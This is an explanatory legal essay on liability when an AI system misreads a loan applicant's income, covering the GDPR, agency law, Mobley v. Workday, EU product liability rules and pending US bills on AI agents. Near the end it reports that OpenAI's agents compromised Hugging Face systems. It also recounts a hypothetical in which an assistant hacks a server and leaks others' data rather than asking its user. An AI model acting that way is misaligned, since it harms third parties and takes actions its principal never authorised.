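Suppose the bank's system misreads the self-employed applicant's second-year income of €27,000 as €21,000, so that the applicant's income appears to have fallen by 38% instead of 21%. The bank refuses the loan, and the applicant loses a €3,000 deposit on a shop lease. The system can't pay compensation, so the applicant has to find a person or company that is liable. That will usually be the bank, whatever the system's function. The function mainly affects which laws the applicant can use and how much of the loss the bank can recover from its software supplier.

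### One misread figure in four functions

The applicant has no loan contract to sue on, and a bank is generally free to refuse a loan. Many legal systems also make a purely financial loss hard to recover without a contract. In the EU, the applicant has a better chance under the GDPR, which requires the bank to take every reasonable step to keep personal data accurate and lets people claim compensation for losses that a breach causes. The applicant must prove the breach, the loss and the link between them. The bank escapes liability if it proves it was in no way responsible. The applicant can also have the figure corrected, which may be worth more than the €3,000 if the bank then grants the loan.

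| Function | What happens | Applicant's likeliest claim | Effect of the officer's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | The system enters €21,000, and the officer refuses the loan | Against the bank, for inaccurate data | The claim fails if the officer would have refused anyway |
| Advisor | The system recommends refusal because of the €21,000, and the officer agrees | Against the bank, for inaccurate data, and under Article 22 if the recommendation counts as the decision | Real judgment by the officer weakens the Article 22 claim |
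| Reviewer | The officer types €21,000, and the system passes the file | Against the bank, for the officer's mistake | The officer caused the error, and the failed check doesn't excuse it |
| Approver | The system refuses the loan | Against the bank, for inaccurate data and for any breach of Article 22 | There is no officer's decision for the bank to rely on |

The officer's decision seldom protects the bank from the applicant's claim, because the officer works for the bank. The decision matters if it means the error did not cause the loss. An officer who opened the tax return, saw €27,000 and refused because of other debts would have refused without the error. Likewise, if the bank's policy is to refuse everyone whose income fell by more than 20%, the correct figure would have led to the same refusal. The applicant has little reason to sue the officer, since employers are normally liable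 for their employees' mistakes at work, but the officer may still become the moral crumple zone inside the bank, taking the blame for the system's error.

The officer's decision matters more when the bank tries to recover its loss from the supplier, usually for breach of contract. The supplier of an analyst or advisor can argue that the officer should have checked the figure against the cited page. That argument is strong if the supplier sold the system as an aid for officers, and weak if it advertised that nobody would need to check. The supplier of a reviewer can say that the officer made the mistake, but the bank paid for software to find such mistakes. The supplier of an approver may argue that it never sold the system for making decisions.

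If a chatbot that advises the applicant directly misreads an uploaded tax return and wrongly says that the applicant can afford €20,000, the applicant may claim for negligent misrepresentation, as in the Air Canada case. If an outside agency supplied the score that the bank followed, the SCHUFA ruling may allow a claim against the agency.

### Actual and apparent authority

In agency law, an *agent* acts for someone else, the *principal*, and can change the principal's legal position. An agent has *actual authority* to do whatever the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said or done. An agent has *apparent authority* if something the principal said or did leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has authority, in which case the principal is bound.

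Suppose a bank privately tells a branch manager not to sign loans above €10,000. The manager signs one for €20,000 at a desk in the branch, on the bank's paper. The manager had no actual authority to make the loan, but the borrower couldn't have known about the limit, so the bank must honor it. The bank can still discipline the manager.

Software fits these rules badly because it isn't a legal agent. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's analysis, cites the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US common law, which treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. A program has no beliefs about what the bank wants, so it can't hold actual authority in the legal sense, even if a role definition gives it authority within the institution.

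A bank can't avoid liability by arguing that its program acted for itself, because the program is an instrument, and what somebody does with an instrument is their own act. Nearly every US state has also adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which programs called "electronic agents" can form binding contracts that no human has reviewed, though they aren't agents in the older legal sense.

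An internal limit gives a bank little protection against outsiders who don't know about it. Suppose the role definition lets the system grant loans of up to €10,000, but a faulty setting allows it to send an applicant a contract for €20,000. Because the bank put the system on its website and let it issue contracts in the bank's name, a court might apply apparent authority by analogy or treat the contract as the bank's own offer. Either way, the outcome would depend largely on what a reasonable applicant would have understood. The limit still helps to show who within the bank made the mistake, and it may support a claim against a supplier whose software was supposed to enforce it.

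The bank is better protected if the applicant knew, or should have known, that something was wrong. Suppose the system misreads an income of €27,000 as €72,000 and prints the wrong figure in the contract. An applicant who notices and keeps quiet may be unable to enforce the loan, because many legal systems don't let people take advantage of a mistake they know the other side has made.

Establishing who knew what is harder when both sides of a deal use programs. In the Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2*, a glitch led a trading program to sell cryptocurrency for 250 times its market price. To judge the deals, the court considered what the programmer had in mind, according to *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, a Business Times article by the chief technology officer of Singapore's government technology agency. That worked because the program always did exactly what its code specified.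 A language model can produce an offer that no programmer considered, so the programmer's intentions are much less informative.

A disclaimer helps most if it changes what the applicant can reasonably believe. "This is an estimate, and only a loan officer can approve your application" could do that if it appears beside the answer. It becomes less effective if the bank regularly pays out loans based on the chatbot's answers alone. A general warning that AI can make mistakes is weaker because it doesn't tell the applicant which statements to doubt. The Business Times accepts that disclaimers can be evidence of care, but considers a blanket warning about unexpected behaviour weak once an agent's actions have real consequences. The bank also can't use a disclaimer to opt out of its GDPR duties.

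### Mobley v. Workday

The applicant might prefer to sue the software supplier, especially if the same fault affected customers of many banks. *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in a federal court in San Francisco, tests whether people can sue the supplier of a system that screened them out. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, which sells recruitment software to employers, and was rejected every time. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. In 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

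The US laws Mobley relied on prohibit discrimination by employers, but they define "employer" to include "any agent" of one. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that a company can be liable as an agent if employers delegate one of their traditional functions to it, such as rejecting applicants. She found Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's software recommended some candidates and rejected others, rather than just mechanically applying the employers' criteria. The agent under this theory is the company, so the ruling doesn't conflict with the rule that software can't be an agent.

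Lin explained the need for this theory with a hypothetical supplier that knows its tool screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, while the employers who use it don't know. The employers can't be liable for intentional discrimination, so without agency liability it appears that nobody would be. She also refused to distinguish between human and automated screening, because a company could then avoid the law by selling software that did the same work as its staff. She dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally, and held that it wasn't an employment agency, which has separate duties.

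In the law review essay *Algorithm as Agent*, Chang (2026) proposes that a supplier's liability should depend on how much weight its software has in a hiring decision. A company whose software rejects people before a human sees their files is an agent. A company that supplies only a searchable database of job candidates is not, and neither is a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download, because no employer has delegated anything to it. If the software only makes recommendations, whether the supplier is an agent depends on whether recruiters really consider them or almost never override them. In the four-function scheme, the supplier of an advisor could therefore become liable because its customers' employees stopped checking the recommendations, which the supplier may have no way to observe.

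One weakness of the theory is the common-law requirement that a principal control its agent. An employer can't see how Workday's software ranks people, let alone direct it. Chang replies that the employer keeps a *right* of control, since it can switch off features, override individual results or end the contract. But customers of almost any software company can do most of these things, so on this reading the requirement excludes very few suppliers. Lin's reasoning also fits the requirement awkwardly, because one of her grounds for holding Workday separately liable was that its customers allegedly didn't control its tools tightly.

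California has partly settled who is liable under its own law. According to Chang, regulations of October 2025 define an employer's agent to include anyone who performs a traditional employer function, even through an automated decision system.

The case is far from a final judgment. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed people over 40 to join a collective claim for age discrimination, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 she let claims under California law proceed, according to CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools*. She also allowed a claim that the software uses signs such as employment gaps as proxies for illness or disability. In September the plaintiffs asked her to certify a class action that could cover millions of applicants.

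On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to refuse that request and dissolve the age group, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). Workday argues that each customer configures the software differently and makes its own decisions, and that nobody has proved the tools assessed most of the applications. If Lin dissolves the group, its members could still sue individually. She plans to hear arguments on the class action in March 2027. Workday denies discriminating and says its customers keep full control over hiring, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. The court hasn't yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

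Even if Mobley wins, the loan applicant couldn't bring the same claim. The laws Mobley relies on concern employment, and a misread digit isn't discrimination unless it harms a protected group more than others. The claim about employment gaps is closer to the loan case, because a system that marks people down for ten weeks without income may be penalizing them for having been in hospital.

### What the EU Product Liability Directive covers

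Under EU law, injured people can sue a manufacturer without proving that it was careless. The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces one from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly covers software, including AI systems and cloud-based programs, but not free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The injured person must still show that the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect or the law requires.

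The directive covers three kinds of damage. One is death or personal injury, including medically recognised harm to mental health. Another is damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes. The last is the destruction or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use professionally. Only individuals can claim, so the bank can't use the directive to recover its own losses.

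The €3,000 deposit fits none of these categories. The applicant wasn't injured, and the software didn't damage property or destroy data. The directive's recitals state that pure economic loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination don't by themselves create liability under it. Financial losses count only if they follow from damage that the directive covers, such as wages lost after an injury. An applicant who became clinically depressed after the refusal would have suffered a kind of harm the directive covers, but would find it difficult to prove that a misread digit made the software unsafe and that this defect caused the illness.

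Liability would be much clearer for a system that renews prescriptions, like the one in Utah, if a company sold it in the EU. A patient injured by a wrong renewal could claim against the manufacturer. A doctor's careless check wouldn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient, because the EU's Product Liability Directive doesn't allow a reduction when a third party contributed to the damage.

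The directive also makes it easier to prove a case against a company that holds all the technical information. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer doesn't comply, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules designed to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctions in normal use. If the case remains excessively difficult to prove for technical or scientific reasons, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or its link to the damage is likely. The manufacturer can rebut each presumption.

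In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which covered claims based on fault and might have helped with purely financial losses. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. But its recitals excluded cases in which a system only gave information or advice and a human then made the decision. It would therefore have helped an applicant refused by an approver, but not one refused by an officer who relied on an analyst or advisor. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, which leaves the applicant with the GDPR and national law.

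### When the bank takes on a provider's duties

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system has far more duties than the deployer. Article 25 transfers those duties to a deployer in three situations, listed in the European Commission's draft guidelines: when it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes another system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk.

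The third situation could easily arise in the loan case. Suppose the bank buys a document reader whose supplier sells it only for extracting figures and consistently excludes credit assessment in its instructions and advertising. The bank then uses it to score applicants' creditworthiness. The model hasn't changed, but the bank has given it a high-risk purpose and becomes its provider. Once the high-risk rules apply, the bank will have to meet all of a provider's duties, including the detailed documentation.

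The bank may not have the information to do this. Under Article 25, the original supplier must normally cooperate with the new provider and give it the necessary information and technical access. That duty doesn't apply if the supplier clearly specified that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one, so the supplier doesn't owe this help to a bank that uses the system for credit scoring anyway. If the supplier advertised the reader for almost any use, credit scoring may already be part of its intended purpose, in which case the supplier remains the provider.

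Article 25 assigns duties that public authorities enforce, but it doesn't itself entitle the applicant to compensation. A breach might still help the applicant show fault under national law. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which should explain the three situations in more detail.

### The defence that the AI acted on its own

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. If the loan case took place in California, neither the bank nor its supplier could escape liability by arguing that the model had misread the figure by itself.

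AB 316 creates no new right to sue and leaves other defences intact. The bank could still argue that the error made no difference, that it couldn't have foreseen the harm, or that somebody else was at fault. A defendant may therefore recast the argument that no human chose the system's action as a claim that nobody could have predicted it, though it would be harder to convince a court of that.

Federal hacking law has a related gap. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act generally requires intentional or knowing conduct, as Dickinson Wright notes, and a company may not know that its agent is breaking into a computer. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents compromised parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act in response to such attacks.

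MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes a bill that would apply the hacking law to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to build in reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. Congress had not passed the bill as of 9 November. It wouldn't cover a misread income figure, but it might apply if the loan system broke into the tax office's computers to find a missing return.

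Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, another Senate bill with a similar name, would have a federal agency identify or develop technical standards for verifying an agent's identity and what its user has consented to. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the questions the bill leaves open include who is liable when an agent exceeds its authorisation.

A May 2026 discussion paper from a group of lawyers and technologists convened by IMDA examines the same problem for Singapore. The Business Times illustrates it with a personal assistant that has to sign its user up for a class at midnight. The server with her data is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks it, leaking other people's personal information. Its reasoning log shows that it would normally have asked her about such a serious step, but assumed that she was asleep and that the class might fill up.

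Anyone who sues for negligence over the leak must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused their loss. Each step is difficult here. The company that built the model may never have heard of the people whose data leaked. The law usually requires a defendant to foresee only the general kind of harm, but a company that offers help with booking classes may not foresee a cyberattack. The cause could be the user's instruction, a missing safeguard or something in the model's training, and an ordinary person has no access to the evidence that would show which it was.

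Liability for the misread income figure is much easier to assign. The bank knows exactly who will suffer if the figure is wrong, and anybody can foresee that a system that reads documents will sometimes misread one. The bank would therefore find it hard to argue that the error was an unforeseeable act of an autonomous machine.

Strict liability, which would make some companies pay regardless of fault, would spare victims most of these problems. Companies would still have a reason to test their agents, since a careful company would cause fewer accidents and pay less compensation in total. Strict liability can also encourage precautions that no court would have thought to require. The Business Times therefore goes too far when it objects that companies would have less incentive to test because those that tested carefully would face the same liability as those that didn't. The harder problem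 is deciding which of the companies involved should pay, since each controls only part of the system.

### Contracts between provider and deployer

The bank and its supplier can agree in advance who will pay for errors. Suppliers often have the stronger bargaining position. Dickinson Wright quotes the updated commercial terms of one of the biggest AI developers, which make the business customer "solely responsible" if the AI makes a mistake. Under such a clause, the bank would probably have to pay for the misread figure even though it did not help build the model.

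In other contracts, the supplier accepts some liability but caps it. Suppose the supplier charges €24,000 a year and limits its liability to one year's fees. If one misread figure costs the bank €5,000, the bank could recover the full amount. If a software fault led an approver to grant 240 bad loans in a night and the bank lost €2,000 on each, it would lose €480,000, and the supplier would pay only 5% of that. The cap matters most for an approver, because its errors can accumulate before an officer sees any of them.

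These clauses bind only the companies that signed them. The bank can't defend against the applicant's GDPR claim by citing its supplier's promises, and the supplier can't use its contract with the bank to exclude liability to people injured by a defective product. Chang regards this as a sensible arrangement, in which the law makes the company that shaped the decision liable to the victim, and the companies then share the cost through an *indemnity*, a promise by one to cover the other's losses. That works only if the company giving the indemnity can pay and the other had enough bargaining power to get a fair one.

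A bank that can't get the clause removed can still ask for narrower promises. The supplier might guarantee a maximum error rate on a specified set of tax forms, give notice before it changes the model, and keep logs that show what the system read. The bank could then prove a breach by measuring the error rate, whereas under a general promise of reasonable quality, the two sides would have to argue about how many misread digits are too many.
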